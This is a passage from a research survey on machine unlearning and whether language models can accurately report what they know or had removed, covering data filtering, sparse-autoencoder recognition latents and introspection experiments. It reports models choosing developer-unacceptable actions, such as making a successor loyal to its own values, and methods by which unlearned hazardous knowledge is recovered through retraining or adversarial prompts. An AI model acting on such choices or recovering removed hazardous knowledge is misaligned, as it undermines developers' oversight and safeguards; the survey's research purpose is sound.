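Rezaei and colleagues gave the unlearning methods no text containing the correct facts, so the corrupted model must have kept those facts while answering falsely. Unlearning by fact replacement is much the same procedure as their corruption, so if a developer trains a model to say that Keltvedt was born in Porto, someone who has the weights and can reconstruct the false text might recover "Tromsø" by unlearning "Porto". But when the researchers replaced common names such as "John" with the names of five of the famous people throughout a large set of encyclopedia passages, accuracy on those five fell from 67 to 31 percent, and no method restored it.

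The study doesn't measure refusal. It used base models, which weren't trained for conversation, and each prompt included five completed answers about other people before the question, a format that strongly encourages an answer. The clean model got about a third of the questions wrong. It presumably guessed at many of those, whereas a model in ordinary conversation might have declined to answer.

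### Filtering hazardous biology before training

In both of these studies, a finished model learns the material to be unlearned through a small amount of extra training. Data filtering leaves material out before training, so there is nothing to unlearn. It gives a more realistic comparison but costs much more. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats.

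Their filter screened hundreds of millions of documents for technical terms that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 papers on hazardous biology. It flagged any document with at least two of these terms, which came to about 8 percent of the main training text. The strong version of the filter removed all flagged documents. In the weak version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored roughly half of them. Both versions replaced what they removed with other text, so every model trained on the same amount of text. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the compute needed for training.

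To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix a flaw in the test. A model can score 46 percent on the WMDP biology questions without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest option, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues kept 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. They also scored 1,076 questions without showing the options, by checking which answer the model gave the highest probability.

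The filtered models did no better than chance on the questions without answer options, and scored between chance and the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers found no loss of general knowledge. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's internal activity on hazardous text. The two approaches performed about equally well without any attack.

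The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the hazardous text, more than ten times what the other safeguards withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking. This second test is more telling because, as in Deeb and Roger's retraining test, knowledge that comes back this way must have been in the weights all along. If a filtered model and a circuit-broken model had both said "I don't know" before this training, only the filtered model's answer would have been true.

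A model that never learned a subject can still be wrong when it says it can't help with it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A filtered model that said "I can't help with that" would therefore be right if the user had supplied nothing, but wrong if the user had supplied the relevant paper.

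As well as filtering the data, the researchers tried mixing false biology into the last phase of training, hoping that wrong beliefs would block the right ones. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false text taught the models enough about the subject to guess better. A developer who replaces facts with plausible inventions may likewise be teaching the model more about a subject it was meant to forget.

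The study doesn't show whether a filtered model would say that it lacks the knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues skipped the training that turns a base model into an assistant and their questions had no option to decline. They released both the filtered and the unfiltered models, so a researcher could test this. The researcher could unlearn the biology from a copy of the unfiltered model, give all three versions the same assistant training, and ask each of them Gu and colleagues' questions about hazardous biology, including whether the model is sure it doesn't know. If the filtered model refused 20 percent of the questions and the unlearned model 2 percent, unlearning would have made the model less likely to acknowledge missing knowledge than if it had never had the data. If both refused 2 percent, the problem would be how such models handle missing knowledge in general, rather than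 unlearning.

### Using training data to test a self-report

Filtering can also remove text about AI itself, for a reason that comes from a debate about consciousness. A language model that says "I am in pain" may only be repeating what people write. Perez and Long (2023) address this problem in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*. They propose training models to answer questions about themselves whose answers researchers can check, in the hope that the skill carries over to questions nobody can check. Their examples include all three kinds of self-report discussed here: whether the model knows the answer to a question, whether it could perform a task, and which training text most influenced a reply.

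This only works if the training data doesn't contain the answers. Perez and Long would therefore remove passages that describe the abilities or design of the model or similar models. To study reports of consciousness, they would also remove documents with words such as "consciousness" and "feel", erring on the side of removing too much. If the model still makes a claim that was absent from its training data, it can't be repeating the claim from there.

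A further control needs no filtering. The researcher trains one copy of a model on ordinary factual questions and questions about the model itself. A second copy trains on the same factual questions and on close substitutes for the personal ones, such as "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" in place of "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" The researcher then divides the first copy's probability of making a given claim about itself by the second copy's. If the probabilities are 30 percent and 10 percent, the ratio is 3, and the training in self-description has made the claim more likely. The ratio does not show whether the training has also made the claim more accurate.

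Borrowed sentences like "that wasn't in my training data" are the concern for unlearning. A model may have read thousands of them in published chatbot transcripts. If it says this about Keltvedt, it may be repeating what chatbots usually say about obscure people.

### What changed when researchers varied the text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this type at some scale, though it studied behaviour rather than the accuracy of self-reports. The team trained four models with 6.9 billion weights, and the baseline started from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI from the training data, about 9 percent of the documents, including stories about hostile machines such as HAL 9000. The other two received the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, which showed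 AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

The test cast each model as an AI assistant and offered it two actions, one acceptable to its developers and one not. In one example, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the official specification or to the model's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the unacceptable action before assistant training. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first column but not those in the second.

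| Training text | Situations covered (%) | New situations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Bad examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 |

A model's choice here is close to a self-report, since it amounts to a statement about what the model would do. The results suggest that such statements depend considerably on what a model has read about other AI systems. The evidence is strongest for the effect of good examples. The bad examples made no difference in new situations, and the unfiltered model was not far from guessing, since random choice between two options gives 50 percent. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per model, which leaves the smaller differences uncertain.

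Some of the effect remained after assistant training. When prompted to be helpful and harmless, the model given good examples made unacceptable choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. But the model given bad examples also made fewer unacceptable choices than the unfiltered one, perhaps because it is easier to train a model out of behaviour it has seen described. A researcher can't predict how a model will later describe itself just from knowing what it has read about AI.

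None of these questions concerned the model's knowledge, abilities or past. The experiment offers limited evidence about unlearning. It suggests that if a developer trained a model on thousands of documents in which AI systems admit gaps in their knowledge, the model would probably admit gaps more often, and might do so whether or not it had them.

### Borrowed claims and missing words

Perez and Long acknowledge that filtering out text about AI has a drawback, because a model that has read nothing about consciousness may be unable to say anything coherent about it. They also require that a model be able to use a term properly in many contexts before anyone relies on its reports. If a model that lacked the term still described the state in its own roundabout words, that would be strong evidence, but they don't claim this is likely.

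Filtering out text about AI would impair the three kinds of self-report to different degrees. People often say things like "I don't know where she was born", so a model needs no AI vocabulary to say it, and filtering would do little to show that the sentence isn't copied from human writing. "I can't use a calendar" requires some idea of what programs do. "Someone removed material about her from me" requires the model to know that it is a trained system and that developers can change it after training. Filtering would be most informative about this last kind of statement, but it would also remove the most knowledge that the model needs to make it.

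Removing AI text also doesn't stop a model from borrowing its self-description. Šekrst asked a model with full assistant training to write its own diary, and it described a typical human day. A model that has read less about AI would probably rely on human accounts even more. Šekrst also found that stock denials of consciousness come mostly from the example dialogues used in assistant training, so filtering only the first and largest stage of training would miss their main source. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same assistant training, which is right for their purpose but would reintroduce any stock phrases it contained.

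Perez and Long suggest two cheaper methods. A developer could train on the text about AI last and save a copy of the model just before that stage, though the finished model may then forget some of what it learned early. Or the developer could label each training passage as likely or unlikely to distort self-reports, then use the "unlikely" label when asking the model about itself. The model still trains on all the text this way, but the same weights learn from both kinds of passage, so the distorting passages probably still have some influence on its answers.

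A narrower filter might avoid much of the dilemma. Tice and colleagues' filter kept basic facts about AI, and after assistant training the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven general tests, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered one. A researcher could similarly keep neutral explanations of training but remove both chatbots' statements about themselves and accounts of which subjects developers delete. The researcher could then supply any missing terms in the prompt, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used information in the prompt well.

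The researcher would then unlearn a subject in one of two copies of this model, explain to both what unlearning is, and ask each whether anyone has removed anything from it. An ordinary model could infer the answer from its inability to discuss hazardous biology and from training data saying that developers often remove that subject, but the filtered model couldn't make this inference. If the unlearned copy still reported a removal more often than the untouched copy, without also answering yes more often to other questions, its reports would have to depend in some way on the change itself.

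## What inside the model marks a subject as known

Models often invent answers about names they have never encountered, so unlearning can't be the only cause of fabrication. But unlearning could make it worse, because a model may hold a recognition signal (internal activity that marks a name as known) separately from the facts about that name. If unlearning removes the answer "Tromsø" but the name Oriane Keltvedt still registers as familiar, the model may treat the question like one about any author it knows and respond with a guess.

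### Finding the signal in unaltered models

Researchers mostly look for such signals with sparse autoencoders. Each number in a hidden state usually plays a part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rewrite the hidden state $x$ as a sum of entries from a much larger dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j + b$$

Here $d_j$ is the fixed direction of entry $j$, $a_j(x)$ is how strongly that entry is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises the use of many entries, so nearly all of them are zero on any given text. The few active ones, called latents, often correspond to something people can name. In a method called steering, researchers add more of a latent's direction to the hidden state and see how the reply changes.

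In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this tool to Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then compared how often each latent was active on the last token of known and unknown names. Some latents responded almost exclusively to one group, across all four kinds of entity. For example, a "known" latent responded to "Michael Jordan" and an "unknown" latent to the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The "unknown" latents were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

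These latents affect what the model does. The conversational version of Gemma declines some questions about unknown entities. Raising the "unknown" latent made the smaller Gemma model decline almost all of 100 such questions and, in another example, a question about a famous basketball player. Changing the weights so that no layer could write in that latent's direction sharply reduced refusals. Raising the "known" latent reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The vectors added to raise the latents were about twice the size of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

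The signal also affects whether the model retrieves facts. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and some of them collect facts from the position of the name. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend more to known names, and that raising the "unknown" latent makes them attend less, even when the name is known.

In the study's one direct test of self-report, the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given entity, and compared the scores of "Yes" and "No". The model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering moved the scores in the expected direction, but only a little for unknown names. So the signal seems to control whether the model declines a question much more than it controls what the model says about its own knowledge.

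Recognising a name is also different from knowing a particular fact. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post, reports that one Gemma model places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and that steering with the entity features still works on this wrong answer. Ferrando and colleagues found another latent related to whether an answer will be wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would distinguish them about 73 percent of the time, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

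### A refusal that familiarity switches off

Researchers at Anthropic described in 2025 how recognition could lead to fabrication. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, they traced which internal features pushed it towards the first word of its reply. The model doesn't know the name Michael Batkin, and when they asked which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. The format of a conversation with an assistant was enough to activate these features, so declining appears to be the default.

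A familiar name turns off the default "can't answer" features. With Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed them, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The closest natural parallel to an unlearned model comes from asking the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and the model refused to answer once they were suppressed enough. When asked about a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention. The model recognised Karpathy's name but lacked the fact it was asked for, and unlearning might create the same condition for Keltvedt.

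This circuit is only part of the explanation. Activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than naturally occurring activity. The default of declining also comes from assistant training. Without the conversation format, the same model guessed that Batkin plays pickleball.

### Moving a name from known to unknown

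If the signal matters, a developer could try to change it directly. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues at NTT did this in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025). Retraining a large model without text about Stephen King is too expensive, so they used the original model's response to invented names to approximate how a retrained model would respond to his. The goal was for "Stephen King" to produce the same kind of internal activity after unlearning as "Jaime Vasquez", a fictional author from TOFU.

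The first step is to find the latents that separate the two groups. For latent $j$ in layer $l$, let $r^{(k)}_{l,j}$ be the share of known names on which it is active, and $r^{(u)}_{l,j}$ the share of unknown names. The recognition score is

$$s_{l,j} = r^{(k)}_{l,j} - r^{(u)}_{l,j}$$

A latent that is active on 70 percent of known names and 20 percent of unknown ones scores 0.5. The researchers treated latents scoring above 0.4 as "known" latents and those scoring below −0.4 as "unknown" latents. They measured activity on the last token of the name, as Ferrando and colleagues did.

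The second step changes the weights. Write $z_j$ for the value of a latent before the autoencoder cuts off low values, $S^{(k)}_l$ and $S^{(u)}_l$ for the two sets of latents, and $c$ for a margin, which the researchers set to 1. The loss for a layer is

$$L_l = \sum_{j\in S^{(k)}_l}\max(z_j + c,\,0) + \sum_{j\in S^{(u)}_l}\max(-z_j + c,\,0)$$

A "known" latent adds to the loss only when its value is above −1, and an "unknown" latent only when its value is below 1. For example, a "known" latent at 3 adds 4, and an "unknown" latent at −0.5 adds 1.5. The loss therefore has a lower bound, unlike the loss in gradient ascent. Training on all layers at once was unstable, so the method picks one layer at random in each round.

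To unlearn Keltvedt, the developer would feed in only her name, "Oriane Keltvedt", and never mention Tromsø, the ferry or the novels. The loss doesn't refer to any facts about her, so removing the model's familiarity with her may not remove the facts.

Yamashita and colleagues tested the method on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used 100 people from RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning famous individuals that includes fill-in-the-blank questions, direct questions, and adversarial prompts designed to draw out the forgotten material. They stopped each method before accuracy on questions about knowledge the models were meant to keep fell by more than 10 percent. The table gives the percentage of questions about the forgotten people that the models still answered correctly. Each older method had three versions, and the table shows the best one for each model.

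| Method | Llama (%) | Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.1 | 80.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 65.5 | 71.6 |
| NPO | 69.3 | 73.9 |
| RMU | 56.9 | 73.9 |
| Known-to-unknown | 46.8 | 57.1 |

The new method caused the most forgetting and barely changed accuracy on retained people, which for Llama fell from 83.9 to 83.5 percent. But the Llama model still correctly answered 37.9 percent of plain questions about the forgotten people, and 56.3 percent under adversarial prompts, so it still held many facts that it didn't give when asked directly.

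### What the older methods leave behind

Yamashita and colleagues also looked inside the models, using 20 of the people. They trained these versions much longer, until the models got no questions right or had gone through 200 rounds, so the internal results don't describe the models in the table.

One measure, the attribute rate, estimates how much information about a person the model's hidden state contains at the end of the person's name. The researchers convert that state into a ranking of words and calculate the fraction of the top 50 that appear in passages about the person. Gradient ascent left this rate almost unchanged in Llama, although the model no longer gave correct answers. The known-to-unknown method lowered it substantially, mainly in the middle and later layers.

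The other measure is how often the strongest recognition latents are active. Gradient ascent partly suppressed the "known" latents but didn't raise the "unknown" ones, from which the researchers infer that the model still recognises the people. The new method changed both sets, but this is less impressive because its loss trains them directly. The attribute rate is a better check, though it is also measured at the last token of the name, where the training acts.

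The paper extends its conclusion to suppression methods in general, and counts NPO among them, but it discusses only gradient ascent in detail. It plots the same measurements for NPO and RMU in an appendix without discussing them. It attributes RMU's weaker forgetting to its random target, which doesn't correspond to any meaningful state such as not knowing a name. That explanation concerns the scores in the table and doesn't establish whether RMU leaves recognition active. RMU's results on Llama also varied from 56.9 to 79.2 percent, depending on whether training used the last token of the name, the whole name or sentences about the person.

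### Does surviving recognition cause fabrication?

The hypothesis requires that recognition survive unlearning, that the facts be lost, and that the surviving recognition cause the invented answer. Yamashita and colleagues' results for gradient ascent support the survival of recognition. They support the loss of facts less well, because the attribute rate hardly changed. Gradient ascent may have left both the recognition signal and the facts in place, and only prevented the model from using the facts to answer.

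Behavioural evidence has the same difficulty. *ShadowBench* (2026) examines models that have unlearned public figures through NPO with a KL retain term. For famous people, the models reconstructed the forbidden name in their written reasoning, with a leakage rate above 74 percent. This is good evidence that the models still identify these people, but they do so by connecting facts, so the facts survived too. For obscure people, the leakage rate was zero, while accuracy on the benchmark's "shadow" questions stayed between 60 and 90 percent. The facts survived but the name did not come up, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis describes.

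*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested models that take both images and text. On average, unlearned models kept 94 percent of the original model's ability to match a person across images and about 82 percent of its ability to link a person across images and text. One model lost all its links between images and text but kept 40 percent of its matches between images. This looks like a clearer case of recognition without facts, but it may only show that the model can still compare faces, as anyone can with two photographs of a stranger.

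None of these studies both measured the recognition signal and counted fabricated answers in the same unlearned model. The best internal evidence comes from gradient ascent, which tends to produce gibberish when developers apply it heavily. NPO is better known for producing fluent, false answers, but there is less evidence about its effect on the signal.

Another explanation doesn't require the signal. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) argues that when NPO makes the right answer less likely, the probability moves to answers with related meanings, such as "Bergen" for "Tromsø". Both explanations can be true. This shift would explain which wrong answer appears, and surviving recognition would help explain why the model answers instead of declining.

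Models that never learned a fact can also fabricate an answer about it. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) prints several models' answers about the date of an invented contract, which was really 1998. The NPO model gave a date in 2019 and the gradient-ascent model one in 2007, but the retrained model, which had never learned about that contract, also made up a date, in 2002. It had learned about other contracts and may have picked up the habit of supplying a date from them. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports a different result for one of the fictional TOFU authors, where the reference model used as the gold standard fell into repetition. These are single examples, but the contract example is enough to show that fabrication doesn't require a signal left over from a forgotten fact.

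To separate the explanations, a researcher could take a model that invents Keltvedt's birthplace after NPO, measure its "known" latents, and then turn them down. If the model then answered "I don't know" instead of "Bergen", and turning down random latents had no such effect, the signal would be a cause of the fabrication. The signal would not be a cause if the model just gave another birthplace, such as "Oslo".

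### Admitting ignorance or only being wrong

Raising the "unknown" latent produces refusals in unaltered models, but it is less clear that unlearning through the same latents does. Yamashita and colleagues counted an answer as forgotten if it didn't contain the correct words, so "I don't know" and an invented birthplace scored the same. They describe the replies as coherent and fluent, which doesn't show whether the model admits that it doesn't know.

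Changing a different kind of latent can leave a model confidently wrong. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) worked with latents for biological topics in small Gemma models. In one case, the model answered a question correctly with over 99 percent probability, and setting the relevant latent to zero made no noticeable difference. When they forced the latent down to about −20, the model gave a wrong option over 99 percent probability. If the model had merely lost the fact, it should have spread its probability over the four options.

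Farrell and colleagues note that destroying a fact differs from replacing it with another, and say it isn't clear which is preferable. For self-report, destroying the fact is better, because the model's uncertainty would then match its loss of knowledge. Their intervention also left the weights unchanged, so the original knowledge was still there. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues later made unlearning with sparse autoencoders permanent by changing the weights.

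Methods that aim for a state of inability are better at getthe model to admit it can't answer. For the contract question, the model changed by LUNAR replied that it could not determine the date. Like ReVa, LUNAR steers the hidden states for forget questions towards those for questions the model already declines. Shen and colleagues choose the layer by comparing the replies with sentences such as an apology for not having the information. They prefer layers whose replies resemble these sentences and don't cite harm as the reason. This selects for an appropriate explanation but doesn't check whether it is true.

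### Turning the signal off while the facts remain

Suppose a developer makes "Oriane Keltvedt" look unknown inside the model but leaves "Tromsø" recoverable from the weights. This could damage the model's self-knowledge more deeply than ordinary refusal training. After refusal training, the model's denial is false, but its recognition signal may still be accurate, and a researcher could use it to show that the denial is false. After the signal itself has changed, both the denial and the signal are wrong about what the weights hold. The denial wouldn't be a lie, since nothing inside the model would mark the name as known, but a researcher who checked it against the signal would be misled.

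Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) found evidence that facts can outlast such a change, reported in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*. They questioned several versions of Llama-3.1-8B about forgotten people indirectly, for example through aliases, descriptions and other languages. The recovery rate was 63.9 percent for the original model and 70.2 percent after LUNAR. Replies contained keywords about the person in about 16 percent of cases both before and after. These results conflict with Shen and colleagues' earlier report that LUNAR resists attacks. However, the LUNAR version in the later study had also lost a good deal of general fluency, which suggests that its settings may not have suited the model.

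Mahmood and colleagues propose a method that finds the direction distinguishing a person from other people, suppresses it, and then trains the weights to reproduce the result. It cut recovery to 20.2 percent and the keyword rate to 4.6 percent. If the model then said it didn't know the person, that would be closer to the truth, though still not fully true, and the researchers don't claim irreversible deletion. In a smaller Llama model, the method stopped every mention of the person's name, but words associated with the person became about three times as likely as before at the start of replies, which reading the replies alone would not have revealed.

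One defense of turning the signal off is that it changes what the model can do. Raising the "unknown" latent reduces attention to the name, so the model may be unable to retrieve the birthplace in ordinary conversation. "I can't tell you where she was born" could then be accurate for a user who asks normally. It would still be false for someone who gets the answer with an adversarial prompt, and it would give Keltvedt little assurance about what the weights contain.

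The defence doesn't cover a system that intervenes only while the model is writing. In *LEMUR*, Zhong, Qiao and colleagues (2026) leave the weights unchanged and monitor the model's uncertainty as it reasons about an image. They found that uncertainty rises just before the model recites a memorised private detail, then drops to almost nothing. When their system detects this pattern, it blocks the protected words and steers the text towards phrases such as "I cannot identify this person from the image". If the model would otherwise have identified the person, that statement about its ability is false, because it can still identify them once the system is off.

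## Whether a model can notice or describe what was taken out of it

Suppose a developer removes a model's knowledge of Oriane Keltvedt, and a user then asks the model whether it has had anything removed. A correct answer would be a lucky guess unless the removal left some sign inside the model that it can use when it replies. There is good evidence that unlearning leaves such signs. It is much less clear whether models can use them, because most of the relevant experiments involve other kinds of change.

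### The traces that unlearning leaves

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen and colleagues tried to tell unlearned models from the originals by their replies. They took four models with between 7 and 34 billion weights and removed hazardous knowledge from each with RMU and, separately, with NPO. They then trained small neural-network classifiers to guess whether a reply came from the original or the unlearned version. Half of the training examples were replies to hazardous questions and half to general exam questions. One classifier used only the reply's text, and another used the model's final hidden states.

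After NPO, the classifier could detect unlearning from the text of the replies alone. Even for Zephyr-7B, the smallest model, it was right 99 to 100 percent of the time, including on questions unrelated to the removed subject. This is not surprising, because NPO had made the replies worse on every subject.

RMU damages a model less, so the model's text shows fewer signs of unlearning. The table shows the text classifier's accuracy on three of the RMU models, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

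| Model | Hazardous questions (%) | General exam questions (%) | Everyday chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 79 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95 | 77 | 65 |
| Yi-34B | 94 | 96 | 87 |

For the fourth model, Zephyr-7B, the classifier scored 91 percent on hazardous questions but only 54 percent on general ones. The classifier that used hidden states was right at least 98 percent of the time for every model on a mixture of hazardous and general questions.

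Even 54 percent accuracy can be enough for an auditor. If the advantage over guessing is real and the errors are independent, a majority vote over 1,000 replies would be right more than 99 percent of the time. A model talking to one user has only that conversation as evidence, so it would have to rely on the internal trace.

In RMU models, this trace of unlearning is clearest in the layers that RMU alters, such as layer 7 in Zephyr and layers 13 to 15 in Yi. By the last layer, the original and unlearned versions overlap along the main direction in which their activity varies, and Chen and colleagues could separate them only with a method that allows curved boundaries. The last layer, from which the model chooses its words, therefore still carries information about the change, but in a form that may be hard to use.

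The researchers also measured how an unlearned model spread its probability over possible next words for each question, and used this to judge whether the question belonged to the removed subject. They were right more than 70 percent of the time on a balanced set of questions.

The main comparisons are all between unlearned models and their originals. A model trained further on poetry, or retrained without the forget set, would also differ from its original, so the classifier may be detecting that a model has changed rather than that something was removed. Its success on unfamiliar models is some evidence of a more specific sign. A classifier trained on Zephyr recognised the RMU versions of Qwen and Yi about 99 percent of the time and that of Llama 75 percent of the time, but one trained on Llama scored only 49 to 58 percent on the other three. The shared sign may also come from RMU's particular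 loss, in which case other methods might not leave it.

Chen and colleagues did not ask the models whether anything had been removed. An outside classifier can find a trace of the removal even if that trace has no effect on what the model says about itself.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured this gap for a simpler kind of change. They gave OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion weights, nine numbered sentences, disturbed its hidden states during one of them, and asked which one. They also trained an outside classifier to answer from the hidden states. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1 percent. By the end, the classifier was right 99.1 percent of the time and the model 89.6 percent. The finished model was right only 37.7 percent of the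 time when they disturbed a slightly later layer. The classifier beat chance even on networks with random weights, so a disturbance can leave a detectable trace in a network that has no self-knowledge.

### Asking a model about a change to its internal activity

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection. The model's description of its state must be accurate. It must also depend on that state, so that a different state would lead to a different description. This dependence must be internal, not a result of the model reading its own earlier replies. The model must also represent the fact about its state in some form before putting it into words.

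If a model said of every obscure novelist that someone had removed material about them, it would fail the second condition, even if the claim were true of Keltvedt. If it first wrote gibberish about her and then concluded from the gibberish that something was missing, it would fail the third, though a user might still find that conclusion helpful.

Lindsey tested Claude models with concept injection. To isolate the concept of capital letters, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activity on text in capitals and subtracted its activity on ordinary text. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's hidden states in another conversation, told the model that researchers sometimes inject "thoughts", and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In the capitals example, Opus 4.1 reported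 something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the models may make up further details about the experience.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation where it didn't fit, as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. So a change inside a model can make it give a false account of what it did, though this account concerned something moments earlier in the same conversation, not the model's training.

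*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests a reason why models often deny an injection that did happen. The researchers injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B. They found features that promote the answer "No" by default, and earlier features that respond to a disturbance by suppressing those "No" features. This resembles how a familiar name suppresses a default refusal. The researchers also suspected that assistant training teaches models to deny having internal states. When they removed the direction responsible for refusals, the share of injections that Gemma detected rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 percent.

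Training can create or remove a model's ability to detect an injection. Before assistant training, Gemma reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there had been one. Another open model could tell the two cases apart only after it was trained to prefer some answers over others.

The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights usually denied an injection, although the logit lens revealed signs of detection that faded in the last layers. After they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false reports rose by only 0.6 points. An unlearned model that says nothing was removed from it may likewise be following a trained habit or responding to an unhelpful prompt.

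Models are worse at identifying a change than at detecting it. Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) found that large open models could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and that they tended to make up common, concrete concepts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results are a little more favourable. With nine possible concepts, perfect identification would give $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits of information about the concept. The model's answers gave 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it. By analogy, an unlearned model might notice that something was wrong when Keltvedt came up, but report that someone had removed material about a film star.

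### Random noise and its likeness to RMU

An injected concept may push a model towards related words, which could be mistaken for a report about the concept. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using disturbances that have no meaning. Dropout sets each number in a layer's output to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining numbers by $1/(1-p)$, so the average stays about the same. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each number.

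Researchers tested eight open models with between 8 and 36 billion weights. In the easier task, the model was given two sentences and had to identify which one the researchers had disturbed. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right about 80 percent of the time or more, and most were always right. The researchers also asked other questions, such as which sentence was about animals, to check that the models weren't just choosing the disturbed sentence regardless of the question. Over a range of strengths at which the models could identify the disturbed sentence, they answered at least 95 percent of these other questions correctly.

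The harder task used only one sentence, and the model had to say whether anyone had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model answered "Yes" more than 12.6 percent of the time. At the highest strengths in the range, most models answered "Yes" at least 66 percent of the time for dropout and at least 95.9 percent of the time for noise.

RMU also creates meaningless activity, so a sentence about the removed material might stand out to the model as a noisy one does. The random disturbances in Rubin and colleagues' experiments are an even closer match, because they push every word of the sentence in the same random direction, much as RMU does.

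But Fornasiere and colleagues left the weights alone and disturbed the model's activity only while it processed the chosen sentence. RMU changes the weights permanently, so the model has to use the changed weights to judge whether anything is wrong. RMU's effect may also be too strong. The models Fornasiere and colleagues tested began to fail simple comprehension questions above a certain level of disturbance, and an RMU model that answers in gibberish may be past that level.

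A researcher could test this by giving an RMU model one sentence about the removed biology and one about gardening, then asking which sentence someone had disturbed. The researcher should also ask the original model, because a model might choose the biology sentence only because it seems a more likely target for interference.

### Does noticing something odd count as introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that none of this establishes introspection in a strong sense. They require that a report depend on internal information that the input alone doesn't supply. They also require that it come from a representation about the model's own state, such as "someone altered my normal activity", rather than just from that activity affecting the answer. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever hidden-state values get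 too large. The rule might be very accurate, but it wouldn't represent anything about itself.

The first requirement rules out some earlier evidence. In one experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's hidden states, and the model learned from examples to predict the groups. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do as well using only the model's initial encoding of the words. A model asked about biology knowledge that was removed from it could likewise guess from what it has read.

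Concept injection meets the first requirement, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But "someone altered my activity" and "something here is unusual" are both true whenever there is an injection, so a correct "Yes" could mean either. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not alter its internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both detected real injections with few false alarms, but they often reported an injection in this condition too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, both models still failed to distinguish the gaslight condition from a real injection.

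Singh and colleagues think training could probably teach a model to make this distinction, and they don't conclude that models lack introspection. They also accept that a model might monitor its own state without knowing what caused it. Their criticism concerns introspection in the strong sense. They don't attribute that sense to Lindsey, who defines introspection by what a model can do.

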